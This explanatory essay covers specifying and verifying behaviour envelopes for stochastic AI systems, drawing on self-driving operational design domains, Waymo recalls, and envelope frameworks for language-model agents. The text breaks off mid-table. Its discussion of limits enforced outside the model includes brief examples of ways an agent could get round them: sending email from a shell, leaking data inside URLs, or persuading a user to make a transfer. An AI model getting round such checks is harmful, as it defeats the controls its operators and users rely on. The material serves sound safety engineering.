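# Specifying and verifying the acceptable behavior of a stochastic AI system before deployment

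## What a behavior envelope is and why sampling makes it hard to state

A behavior envelope is a written statement of what an AI system may do. It specifies the conditions in which the system may act, the actions it may take in them, the failure rate its operator tolerates, and what happens when the system reaches a limit. A developer can write one before deployment and then check whether the system stays within it.

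A behavior envelope closely resembles the operational design domain that makers of self-driving cars state, which is the set of conditions under which the automated system is designed to work. In December 2021 NIST, the US standards agency, extended this idea with an "operating envelope specification", a structured description of the driving environment that engineers can use in calculations. By 2026 several groups were using similar terms for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan a task and carry it out through other software.

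A reviewer can read the code of an ordinary payments program and find every line that moves money. A language model has no such lines, because its behavior comes from a very large set of learned numbers and, usually, a random draw at every step.

### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary based on the text so far. A separate routine, the decoder, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text.

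The conversion from scores to probabilities is a formula called softmax. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the probabilities spread out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (Real systems would split these names into several tokens.)

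| Next token | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lookup_order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate_case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask_clarify | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny_request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Lowering the temperature moves probability toward the top-scoring token, but it never brings the others to zero. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of a denial is about 0.0008. An agent that sampled from these scores ten thousand times a day would still deny about eight customers.

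Truncation does set some probabilities to zero. Top-k sampling drops all but the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. With k = 2 and a temperature of 1, the toy agent looks up the order 76% of the time and escalates the case 24% of the time. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps the top three tokens, so a denial is impossible at this step. But which tokens are dropped depends on the scores, which depend on all the preceding text. If a customer words the complaint differently, a denial may become possible.

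### Why temperature zero does not settle it

An obvious way to remove the randomness is to take the top-scoring token each time, which is called greedy decoding. Software that offers a temperature of zero does this because the formula is undefined at T = 0. In theory, the same prompt then always gives the same text.

In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI lab Thinking Machines, describes a test that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

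The answers varied because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different scores, which is enough to swap two tokens that are almost tied. When Thinking Machines substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, they took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

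Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's scores when it processed text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (about 0.19%), always where the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other. One changed token alters everything after it, and on a set of school math problems, 53.8% of the generated answers differed somewhere between the two settings. Extra training to widen the gaps between leading scores reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

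They also found that batching made no difference with 512-token texts at any batch size they tried, but disturbed more than half the steps with 384-token texts in batches of 8 or 16. A developer who tested only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that the system was perfectly repeatable.

Developers who rent a model from a provider have even less control. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that across thousands of completions from OpenAI's service with fixed random seeds, the outputs still diverged at a small number of token positions. Some models no longer offer sampling settings. Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores temperature, top-k and top-p, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

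If a provider made its model perfectly repeatable, the developer would know that yesterday's test prompt will give the same output tomorrow, which is useful for tracing a fault. But a customer's message that differs from the test prompt by one word is a new input, and repeatability gives no information about what the model will do with it.

### From text to actions

An agent's output can cause problems beyond a wrong sentence in a chat window, because it also makes other software run. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the usual arrangement, in which the developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. When the model's output includes a tool request, the developer's code reads it, runs the operation and sends the result back as new text. The cycle repeats until the model's output contains no more tool requests. A sample request in Anthropic's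 *Handle tool calls* is little more than a tool name, get_weather, and two arguments, a city and a temperature unit.

So a few tokens can change a system's real-world effects. In the customer-support case, they determine whether the system looks up an order or escalates a dispute. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a database query selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in the next. The live database, the clock and the web pages an agent reads also change between runs, and no decoder setting can prevent that.

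A developer cannot list everything the system might output and strike out the bad entries, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ strings of just 20 tokens. The developer also cannot dismiss most of these strings as impossible. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that softmax gives every string of tokens a probability above zero, including strings that spell ordinary words in ways no tokenizer would produce. Truncated sampling removes many strings, but which ones it removes depends on the prompt, so there is no single shorter list to review.

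Rules work better when written about actions than about strings. A thousand differently worded outputs may contain the same request to transfer $50 to the same person, and a rule about transfers can be defined using only the recipient and the amount. Rules about email are harder to write because the body of a message is itself free text.

### Rare, blocked or impossible

A developer who has given up on listing outputs can still claim that an unwanted behavior is rare, that outside code blocks it, or that it cannot occur because the system has no tool for it. Developers tend to use the word "safe" for all three, but the claims need quite different evidence.

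Evidence that a behavior is rare comes from running the system many times and counting how often the behavior occurs. The resulting estimate holds "only for inputs like those tested" (*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, 2026). Telling a model never to email account numbers may make that behavior much less probable, but it doesn't rule it out, because the instruction is only more text for the model to condition on. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) states that "prompts are not enforceable constraints" and argues that "almost always safe" is not safe enough where a rare failure causes most of the damage. That seems right for emptied bank accounts and much less so for clumsy wording, since whether rarity is enough depends on how much harm one failure does.

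Blocking, by contrast, uses code outside the model to inspect each request and refuse the bad ones before anything happens. Dai and colleagues describe the model in such a system as a "proposal mechanism". If the code refuses transfers above $500, it refuses them whether the model proposes one a year or one a minute, so the argument no longer depends on the model's probabilities. It depends on whether the code inspects every action and recognizes the bad ones, and neither is guaranteed. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, so the search has usually already happened by the time the developer's program receives the response and can check it. And if recognizing a bad action requires judgment about meaning, the checker will itself make mistakes, and the developer will again have to estimate an error rate.

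Leaving the tool out gives the strongest claim and the easiest to check, because the reviewer only has to read the list of tools. A model can describe sending an email, but it can't send one without a tool that sends email. General-purpose tools weaken the claim. An agent without an email tool may still be able to send email from a command line, and an agent that can open any web address can leak data inside the address. A model with no transfer tool can also persuade the user to make the transfer.

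### The four parts of an envelope

Published definitions of the envelope differ in what they include. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) defines an "Agent Operating Envelope" that covers permitted and prohibited actions, the accounts and tools in scope, limits on resources and duration, and the conditions for escalating to a person or revoking the agent's authority. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) defines an "Agent Operational Envelope" under which a run complies only if every step does. Neither envelope includes a tolerated failure rate. *AI-GRACE* puts acceptance criteria in a separate record of what the developer must demonstrate.

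For a system that samples its outputs, the rate belongs in the envelope. If the document says only "never", one failure in a million runs breaks it, and no finite number of clean test runs can confirm it. The four parts are therefore these:

- **Conditions.** The users, inputs, data, tools and model version for which the envelope holds.
- **Permitted actions.** What the system may do under those conditions, including limits that depend on what it has already done.
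- **Tolerated failure rate, with a confidence level.** The rate needs a unit, such as failures per action or per episode, an episode being one complete run of an agent on a task. A 95% confidence level means that a system whose true rate is above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time.
- **Response at the limit.** What happens when the system proposes a forbidden action or finds itself outside the stated conditions. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), the software blocks plans that fall outside the approved conditions, and leaving those conditions triggers a minimal risk condition, a stable, low-risk state such as a stopped car.

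### An email and payments assistant

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses an example small enough to fill in completely. An assistant acts for one user through tools that include `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`. It must keep three rules:

1. Never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
2. Never let the day's total transfers to any one recipient exceed a cap, with a trusted clock deciding which day it is.
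3. After the user revokes access, send nothing further.

Code can check the cap and the revocation rule exactly, because both need only arithmetic and record-keeping. The email rule depends on whether a message contains personal data. A string of nine digits might be a tax number or a parcel number, so Ray has a judge decide, which is a classifier that is sometimes wrong. The table shows one possible envelope for a version of the assistant with only these two tools. Its numbers are all invented for illustration.

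| Part | Entry for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Conditions | One signed-in user; messages in English; one fixed model version; a clock, a transfer record and a revocation flag that the assistant cannot edit |
| Permitted actions | Email to anyone on the approved list; email without personal data to anyone else; transfers up to $500 per recipient per day; no email or transfer after revocation |
| Tolerated failure rate | Personal data to an unapproved recipient: at most 1 episode in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Cap and revocation: no failures |
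| Response at the limit | Block the action and tell the user; after three blocks in one episode, stop and hand the task to a person; if the clock or transfer record fails, switch transfers off |

The "no failures" entry is reasonable only because outside code enforces those two rules. A developer who relied on the prompt to enforce the $500 cap would have to specify a failure rate for that rule too. The assistant also has no tool for editing the approved list, so it cannot add a recipient to get around the email rule unless someone later adds such a tool.

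Filling in the table requires decisions, such as whether "Send nothing further" applies only to email or also to money. The entry above covers both. Switching off transfers when the clock is broken is safe unless a payment, such as rent, is due that day.

Specifying means making decisions of this kind about what is acceptable, and verifying means finding out whether the system complies. Cuneo and colleagues separate the two in their example of a fictional bank's assistant. The bank has written down what the assistant may do and which controls it needs, but several of those controls do not exist yet, so the recorded decision permits engineering and testing but not deployment.

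The opposite failure is easier to miss. Under the envelope above, the assistant could send $500 to each of ten strangers at 11:55 p.m. and another $500 to each of them ten minutes later. No recipient gets more than the cap on either day, so every check passes even though the user has lost $10,000.

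## How self-driving cars are limited to stated conditions

The envelope for the payments assistant began with its conditions of use. Makers of self-driving cars write a far more detailed list of conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), and engineers have built standards, file formats and test methods around it. But the list doesn't specify how the car should behave within those conditions, and some of the best-documented robotaxi failures of 2025 and 2026 happened on ordinary streets in good weather.

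### Writing the domain down

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a vocabulary of driving automation from the engineering society SAE. An ODD is the set of "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system or feature thereof" is meant to work. It includes limits on weather, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. ASAM, an association that writes standards for car developers' software tools, warns against confusing the ODD, which describes the conditions the system can handle, with the "operational domain", which is the car's actual surroundings. A car leaves its ODD when its surroundings no longer meet those conditions, even if it has not moved.

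Standards sort the attributes into three groups: scenery (fixed surroundings, such as road types and junctions), environment (weather and light), and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car's own speed). ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) sets out the full hierarchy. The British standards body has updated its guidance on using the hierarchy with more examples (BSI, 2025).

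Here is a short ODD for an imaginary urban robotaxi, with invented numbers. The hours have their own row because they are easy to overlook.

| Group | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped, paved streets in a 60 km² zone, with speed limits up to 35 mph | Freeways; railway crossings; streets under more than 5 cm of water |
| Environment | Rain up to 5 mm per hour, averaged over ten minutes; visibility of at least 200 m | Snow, ice, heavier rain, thicker fog |
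| Dynamic elements | Own speed up to 35 mph; cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians nearby | Parades and other crowds in the roadway |
| Hours | 5 a.m. to 1 a.m. | 1 a.m. to 5 a.m. |

The units matter because they let a program check a rain gauge reading against a limit, such as 5 mm per hour, when two engineers might disagree about whether the rain is "light".

The table has no entry for hail, and ASAM accepts that no list of attributes will be exhaustive. It asks instead that an operational design domain (ODD) classify every attribute on the chosen list as inside or outside. Whoever writes the ODD also needs a default for anything unlisted, which a restrictive ODD excludes and a permissive one includes. The restrictive default is safer in principle, but it helps only if the car can detect that it has met something unlisted.

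### From a domain to a set of tests

An ODD contains no events, so a tester creates a scenario by choosing part of the domain and deciding what the vehicles and people in it do. One scenario from the table might have a car turn left across the robotaxi's path at a wet T-junction. Testers also write scenarios just past the limits, such as rain at 6 mm per hour, to check whether the car detects that the limit has been exceeded and stops.

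To measure coverage, testers divide each attribute into bands and check which combinations their scenarios include. Three bands of rain, three of light, four street types, five kinds of junction and six kinds of road user give 1,080 combinations, not counting the different ways the road users could move. Combinatorial testing shortens the list by requiring only that every pair of values from different attributes appear together in some test, which takes at least 30 tests in this example.

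Software can check whether a car is within its operational design domain (ODD) if the ODD is written in a format the software can read. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of such a format, OpenODD, in April 2025. Engineers can write the ODD in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), in a spreadsheet, or in ASAM's existing scenario language. An OpenODD description has a taxonomy, which names the attributes, and rules that include or exclude particular conditions. The same format can describe the conditions around a car at a given moment. A program can translate both descriptions into logical formulas and use a solver to check whether the current conditions satisfy the ODD.

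Full coverage still doesn't give a failure rate, because the mix of tests may not match the mix of situations on the road. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with an image classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% if those numbers are swapped. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on photographs taken there would be 90.7%.

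Wiesbrock proposes attaching a probability to every class of situation in the ODD. If $p_c$ is the share of operation that falls in class $c$, and $f_c$ is the system's failure rate there, the overall failure rate is

$$F = \sum_c p_c f_c$$

The engineer specifies how often each value occurs by itself and how the attributes depend on one another (for example, snow is rare in July). An algorithm then computes the joint probability of every combination, since nobody could write them all down by hand. Testers can use these probabilities to draw scenarios in proportion to how often they occur, or to reweight the results of tests they have already run.

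The method needs classes so narrow that the failure rate is about the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly achieve this systematically, but argues that a rough model is better than none. His worked example is a train, whose surroundings are much simpler than a city street. For cars, I think rare situations are a further concern. A situation that makes up a millionth of all driving barely changes $F$ even if the car fails in it every time, and that failure might kill someone. Testers therefore need to add deliberately chosen rare cases to the representative sample. A later section covers how many tests a low failure rate requires.

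### Leaving the domain

While driving, the car has to detect when conditions no longer match the ODD. It can check the zone and the hours with a map and a clock, but it needs a sensor or a weather feed to detect rain, and a camera can only estimate the depth of water on a street. ISO's standard does not cover monitoring, so makers have to design it themselves. The car also needs enough warning to act. If it takes 90 seconds to find a place to park, it must start looking at least 90 seconds before the heavy rain arrives.

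What happens when a self-driving car reaches the limits of its stated conditions depends on its level of automation. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its system as Level 4 on SAE's scale. A Level 4 car drives itself only within limited conditions, and nobody has to take over when it reaches those limits, so it must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. For a robotaxi, this usually means parking at the curb. Stopping in the lane is quicker but may block a fire engine.

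A self-driving car can detect a dangerous condition and still respond wrongly. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Texas came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

Waymo recalled the software on 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, it narrowed the cars' operating domain on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This is a sensible stopgap, but it depends on forecasting floods street by street. On November 18, 2026, Waymo tracked a storm approaching the San Francisco Bay Area and reduced its fleet in advance, but one car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke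 down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

Stopping can be safe for one car but cause problems when many cars in a fleet do it. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes requests confirmation of its decision from a remote worker, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Cars waited for answers on streets that were already jammed. The company eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over. Stanford CIS discusses images of the outage in which some robotaxis blocked others.

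Traffic signals without power were within the cars' operational design domain (ODD), and the cars had a rule for them. But an ODD written for a single car doesn't limit how many requests for help the whole fleet can make. Suppose 500 cars each ask for help once every ten minutes, or 50 requests a minute in total. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 25 workers can just keep up. At 60 requests a minute, the queue grows by ten every minute, and no individual car can detect the cause. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively, which presumably means fewer human checks.

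### Limiting what the car does

An ODD limits the conditions in which a car may drive but sets few limits on how it drives in them. A robotaxi that drives at 30 mph past a school bus while children are getting off, on a dry street at noon, complies with every line of the table above, so makers need other tools to rule out such behavior.

The simplest specification is a list of behavioral competencies, which are things the car must be able to do, such as yielding to a pedestrian or obeying a police officer's hand signals. Testers turn each competency into scenarios with a pass mark. Passing shows that the car can behave correctly, but doesn't show that it always will.

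Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017, replaces some of these judgments with formulas. The best known gives the minimum distance a car must keep from the one in front. It assumes a bad case: the front car brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car speeds up throughout its reaction time before it starts to brake. The required gap is the distance the rear car then travels minus the distance the front car travels:

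$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the rear car's reaction time, and $a$ is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$, and the front car at no more than $b_{\max}$.

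Suppose one car is following another, both at 15 meters per second (about 34 mph). If the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a half-second reaction time and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the minimum safe gap is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or about 25.7 meters. A program outside the driving model can compute this minimum many times a second and apply the brakes whenever the actual gap is shorter, regardless of how the model arrived at its plan.

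The guarantee depends on the values used in the formula. If a wet road cuts the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the required gap rises to 36.4 meters, so the braking rate in the formula has to be achievable in the heaviest rain the ODD allows. If the front car hits a wall and stops instantly, the rear car needs almost 40 meters. The formula also covers only collisions, so a car can keep the required distance while illegally passing a school bus.

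Traffic law is harder to reduce to one formula because its rules conflict. A driver may have to cross a solid line to get around a stalled truck. In 2019 engineers at the self-driving company nuTonomy proposed "rulebooks", in which each rule has a score for how badly a planned path would violate it, and the rules are in order of priority. The software compares paths on the most important rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties.

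When a car faces a school bus with its stop arm out, the rule "stay stopped for a school bus" may conflict with "do not hold up buses and other priority vehicles". If the first rule ranks higher, the car waits for as long as it takes, because waiting violates only the lower-ranked rule. If the order is reversed, the car drives on.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars made nearly the same mistake in the fall of 2025. The company has not said that it uses a rulebook, but the fault was in how the software prioritized its behaviors. As Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software included features to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A car stopped for a school bus could determine that it was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and start moving again while the stop arm was still out.

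The features were old, but the behavior appeared only after a software release on August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. This change led the cars to determine more often that they were in the way. The domain stayed the same, so a maker that repeats its checks only when the domain changes would have missed the problem.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025, and later filed a recall. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. But the violations continued. At 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigator, reports that the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus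 with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

The street had a 35 mph limit, the weather was clear and the road was dry. Both the software fault and the worker's mistake were therefore failures of conduct inside the domain, and a tighter ODD would have prevented them only by keeping the cars off streets that school buses use. The Austin case also shows that asking a person is one more step that can fail. (Human drivers did no better that morning: five other vehicles passed the same bus.)

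In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software fix was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

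### What regulators ask makers to declare

Countries have mostly let the maker state the domain and then asked for evidence that the car is safe in it. Under a UN framework document, the maker's description of the domain should cover at least the road types, geographic area, speed range, weather, and times of day.

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The drafts relied more on these two requirements, and on monitoring and reporting after release, than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This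 is probably unavoidable when each manufacturer's system is designed for different conditions, but it makes the process depend heavily on whoever reviews the safety case.

The regulation cannot take effect before early 2027, because a notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object to the text, which the Secretary-General received on July 28. A parallel set of global rules also requires virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 ties each authorization to the places and circumstances in which the car can drive itself safely and legally.

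The US does not require federal approval before a self-driving car is released. Makers certify their own vehicles and must report safety defects, which makes the recall filings informative. NHTSA is considering going further. In October 2026 it submitted a paper to a UN working group, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists behavioral competencies, work zones and remote assistance among the paper's possible chapters. California requires more than federal law does. Its 2018 rules for driverless cars required the maker to name the ODD in its permit application and certify that the car could not drive itself outside it.

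California can also narrow a domain after release. In April and May 2026, 13 Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the problem to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The company restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on June 25. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight similar incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more that occurred days after another update.

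That month California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The ban removes freeways from the domain but does not improve the software's ability to recognize closed lanes, which also occur on city streets.

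## Writing an envelope for a language-model agent

California could exclude freeways from Waymo's domain because people agree on what a freeway is and a car can find its position on a map. A general-purpose language model has no comparable map of the tasks people use it for, which include drafting wills, fixing code and asking about chest pains. Proposals for limiting such a system range from adapted driving standards to long prose documents about conduct, and they differ most in who can check them.

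### Choosing a domain first

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argued that nobody can assess the risk of a general model until someone states what it is for. Khlaaf called the task "intractable" because the model has so many applications, each with its own risks. A model that answers wrongly one time in fifty may be fine for suggesting recipes but dangerous for providing drug doses. An average over both uses is of little help in judging the risk of either.

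Khlaaf draws a comparison with aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. No regulator has a standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every use, so Khlaaf would assess the risks of a model separately for each intended use.

The paper also separates safety from doing what the designer intended. A self-driving car might be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement might forbid it from crossing a lane boundary if this would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 m/s². The car can meet the first requirement while breaking the second. Similarly, an email assistant can send exactly the message its user asked for and expose someone else's medical history.

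To describe the domain of an AI system, Khlaaf proposes five categories. The right-hand column below applies them to the email and payments assistant.

| Category | What it covers | The assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, with 17 sample fields such as law, health and finance | Personal correspondence and payments |
| Users and agents | End users, people whose data the system handles, reviewers, data labelers | The account holder and everyone who writes to them |
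| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise, such as training data, source code or an interface | Incoming email; the transfer tool |
| Protected characteristics | Race, age, disability, health status and others | Health details in a message thread |
| Assets | Data, money, computing power, staff | The bank balance and the mailbox |

An assessor goes through the combinations and writes down each hazard. One of Khlaaf's sample entries describes a skin cancer classifier that misses cancers on darker skin because its training data underrepresents some groups. The entry has the domain "human health", the vector "training data" and the characteristic "race". The hazard's risk is rated 2B: 2 for "critical" severity and B for "probable" frequency. The team then adds mitigations and rates the hazard again.

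These categories make a good checklist for finding hazards but a poor boundary for a running system. "Race" and "assets" identify who or what might come to harm, but they don't define when the system should stop, as a limit of 5 mm of rain per hour does for a car in a driving domain. The letter in the rating also has a weak basis, because Khlaaf leaves the estimation of likelihoods out of scope. Her reason is that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

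### When generality is the product

The obvious reply is that customers buy a general model because they can use it for many things. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares AI to basic internet infrastructure, and says the company therefore imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only where it believes they are necessary for the broad range of people who use its models. A list of approved uses for ChatGPT would either forbid many uses that people value or be so long that it excluded almost nothing.

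Khlaaf answers that nobody has to evaluate every conceivable task before assessing one. The two positions are compatible if the model's developer describes conduct that should hold everywhere, and a hospital or bank that uses the model for one purpose specifies the domain for that use. This division fails for a consumer chatbot, because the developer is also the operator and nobody narrows the domain afterward.

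Banks face the same difficulty internally. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from a project of the non-profit MLCommons, describes a platform at the payments company Stripe that connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools. Teams continuously build and change their own agents on it. A single statement of limits for such a platform would be "too broad to bind anything", so the draft proposes a ceiling instead. The platform's owner states the most autonomy any agent can have, which actions the software makes unavailable, and how the platform keeps each session away from other sessions' data. A single counterexample is enough to disprove any of these claims. Each agent built on the platform then needs its own, narrower statement.

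A ceiling of this kind seems the most useful requirement for a general system, because it limits what the software around the model allows and can be written without predicting what people will ask for.

### Noticing the edge of a domain in text

A car can detect rain with a sensor, but a language model has only the text it is given. OpenAI concedes that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation", the user's intent or what happens to its answer afterward. Suppose a developer limits a health assistant to general information and excludes advice on actual patients. Someone types, "What is the maximum dose of paracetamol for a child of 12 kg?" The writer may be a pharmacy student or a parent about to give a dose. Both would type the same words, so no classifier could determine from that message alone which of them wrote it.

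Ordinary code can check conditions that don't depend on the meaning of text, such as which account has signed in, which model version is running, which tools the model has and what time it is. An envelope is easier to enforce if it uses such conditions wherever possible, as the one for the payments assistant mostly did.

For the rest, Hsu and colleagues expect the agent to recognize when a request or a piece of data lies outside its domain, and then to halt, refuse or escalate. Their example is a market research agent that should refuse an instruction about a margin call, which is a demand that an investor put up more money to cover losses. But this makes the model its own sensor, and it will sometimes be wrong. As an invented example, an agent might get 10,000 requests a day, 1% of them outside its domain, and recognize 95% of those while wrongly refusing 2% of the legitimate ones. It would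 then go ahead with 5 requests a day that it should have refused and turn away 198 that it should have handled.

The five misses matter much less if the research agent has no tool for moving money.

### A five-part envelope for a compliance analyst

Tuan and Sanyal write their Agent Operational Envelope as a tuple, meaning an ordered list of parts:

$$\mathcal{E} = \langle \Pi, \Sigma, \Phi, \Gamma, \Lambda \rangle$$

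The paper's example envelope is for an agent that does anti-money-laundering work at a US financial company. Such companies must file a currency transaction report when a cash transaction exceeds $10,000, and a suspicious activity report when they suspect a crime.

| Part | Entry for the analyst agent |
|---|---|
| Π, permitted actions | Flag a transaction, file either kind of report, escalate; may not approve loans or execute trades |
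| Σ, domain scope | Money-laundering rules, customer identity checks, sanctions |
| Φ, safety properties | Never tell customers that they are the subject of a suspicious activity report; always verify identity before account access |
| Γ, governance constraints | Federal regulations and regulators' guidance |
| Λ, autonomy level | Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 3: acts alone within its limits and escalates when uncertain |

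A trace is the record of one run, in which states $s_i$ alternate with actions $a_i$. It complies with the envelope if all of these hold at every step $i$:

$$a_i \in \Pi, \qquad \mathrm{domain}(s_i) \subseteq \Sigma, \qquad \varphi(s_i) \text{ for every } \varphi \in \Phi, \qquad \gamma(s_i, a_i) \text{ for every } \gamma \in \Gamma$$

In words, the action is on the permitted list, the subject matter stays within scope, every safety property holds, and the action breaks no regulation.

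The notation is exact, but only some of the checks are. A program can look up an action in a list, but to compute $\mathrm{domain}(s_i)$ it has to turn a conversation into a set of subjects, which again raises the problem of detecting the edge of a domain in text. The rule against disclosing a report is even harder to check. An agent that writes "our compliance team is still looking at your account" hasn't mentioned a report, but a money launderer would understand that there is one. The identity rule is easier to check if the state records whether the identity check took place.

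The test does not include the autonomy level, so a level 2 agent that acts despite being uncertain can produce a compliant trace unless another rule covers the case.

An agent can also perform a permitted action incorrectly. Tuan and Sanyal describe a screening agent that they ran at a Vietnamese commercial bank in shadow mode, with its results kept out of real decisions. The agent handled 27 new-customer cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a name-conversion setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank wanted the agent to screen names, so a list of permitted actions would not have exposed the fault. A simple test with an accented name could find it, but only if someone thought to write that test.

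### Generating the tests

Tuan and Sanyal try to automate that step. They start from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, regulations and performance measures. For each regulation, the procedure generates at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should reject a violation. If a rule has a threshold, such as $10,000, the procedure also generates scenarios just above and just below that threshold. For each permitted action, it generates adversarial scenarios, such as attempts to persuade the agent to skip a check.

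Their pilot compared four ways of prompting a language model to write scenarios. It covered fintech, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. Each method produced three sets of 30 scenarios for each of the five settings, for a total of 1,800. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios tested. The team also planted 25 faults in agents and counted how many the scenarios exposed.

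| What the scenario writer received | Requirements covered | Planted faults exposed in runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry only | 41% | 48% |
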